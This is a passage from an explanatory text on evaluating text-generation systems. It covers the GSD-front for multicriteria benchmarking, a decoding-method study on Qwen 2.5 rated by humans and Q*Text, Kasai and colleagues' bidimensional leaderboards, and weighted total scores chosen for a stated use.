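If some permitted functions score S higher and others score T higher, the two systems stay unranked. The result is a front, which contains every system that no other system beats under all permitted functions.

The method differs from an ordinary average even when human ratings are the only criterion. Suppose one system gets a 3 on each of four texts, and another gets 2, 2, 4 and 5. The second has the higher average, 3.25, but a reader who regards a 2 as a failure might prefer the first, so the method does not rank them. If the second system's ratings were 3, 3, 4 and 5, it would be better under any interpretation of the scale, and the method would rank it first.

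Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, developed the method to compare classifiers, programs that sort data into categories. They prove that the GSD-front is never larger than a Pareto front that requires a winner to be at least as good on every data set. It can be smaller because the method compares each classifier's whole range of results. One classifier can therefore beat another even when the two do well on different data sets, provided its results as a group are better.

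Garces Arias and colleagues had the language model Qwen 2.5 continue 50 openings of Wikipedia and news articles with each of five methods for choosing the next word from the model's probabilities. Beam search tracks several likely continuations at once, contrastive search discourages repetition, and three sampling methods draw words at random with different limits. With the human original, each opening had six continuations. Two of the researchers rated all 300 texts from 1 to 5 without knowing where they came from. The texts were also scored with Q\*Text, an automatic metric.

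None of the five methods beat the human texts across all three scores, and each comparison was statistically significant. The researchers describe the human texts as having "superior or equivalent quality", but the test does not show that, because the same result could occur if the human texts were better on one score and worse on another. The researchers did not test the five methods against one another, so the study does not show which of them to use.

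The conclusion is also fragile. It would hold if one of the 50 openings came from a different population than the rest, but not if two did. The raters agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.52. Because each rater counted as a separate criterion, a method had to beat the human texts on both raters' scores and on Q\*Text to remove them from the front, which is harder when the raters disagree.

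A bigger limitation is that none of the three scores isolated one criterion. The raters gave overall marks, and Q\*Text is a weighted total of coherence, diversity and predictability, with weights tuned to match human ratings. The method could handle separate scores for fluency and faithfulness, but this experiment didn't use them. Q\*Text also doesn't check facts, and changing its weights can't fix that. In the 2024 study, five continuations of a sentence about an officer named Headlam gave him five incompatible jobs in 1950–51, so at least four were false. They scored between 68 and 87 out of 100, and the human text scored 87.

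### Leaderboards for systems and metrics

In *Bidimensional Leaderboards*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022) tried to improve the single score used to rank systems. Developers can submit either generation systems or metrics to their leaderboards. The site ranks the metrics by their correlation with human scores on individual texts, then ranks the systems by the best metric. When someone submits a better metric, the site can use it to rescore all the stored outputs, so researchers don't have to keep using BLEU just to compare new systems with old ones.

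The site also fits a weighted combination of three metrics to the human scores. The table compares its correlation with that of the best single metric.

| Task | Best single metric | Combination of three |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English translation | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| English–German translation | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Image captions | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| News summaries | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The gain for Chinese–English came mainly from a metric that compares the translation with the source and needs no reference text. For summaries, one unusual system, a GPT-2 model not trained on summaries, distorted the weights. Without that system, the combination beat the best single metric for summaries too.

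Kasai and colleagues chose these weights to predict one human score per text, not to represent a user's priorities. For summaries, that score was the plain average of SummEval's coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance ratings. On that average, NEUSUM gets 4.23 and GPT-2 gets 3.58, even though GPT-2's summaries were more coherent. The leaderboards therefore improve the total score but do not show the separate criteria. They could do both, since they store every output and metric, and Kasai and colleagues note that users could combine the ratings differently for another purpose. Ranking metrics separately for each criterion would still require the kind of check that showed CHRF to be a poor measure of coherence.

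### A total for a stated use

A weighted total is reasonable when the weights are chosen for a particular use. A hospital that wants to translate leaflets could exclude any system that changes doses too often, then rank the rest with 80 percent of the weight on faithfulness and 20 percent on fluency. An advertising agency could weight the same ratings differently and choose another system, and both choices could be right. An organisation that does both kinds of work might do best to buy two systems.

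Evaluators who publish a total score should say what it is for. Kocmi and colleagues did this with the preliminary WMT 2025 ranking, which they released to help teams write their system descriptions, not as a final result. Readers with other purposes also need the weights and the separate scores, so that they can calculate their own total or apply their own minimums.

When two leading systems have opposite strengths, it is also worth publishing the weight at which their ranking reverses, such as 47 percent for RDFpyrealb and OSU-CompLing.
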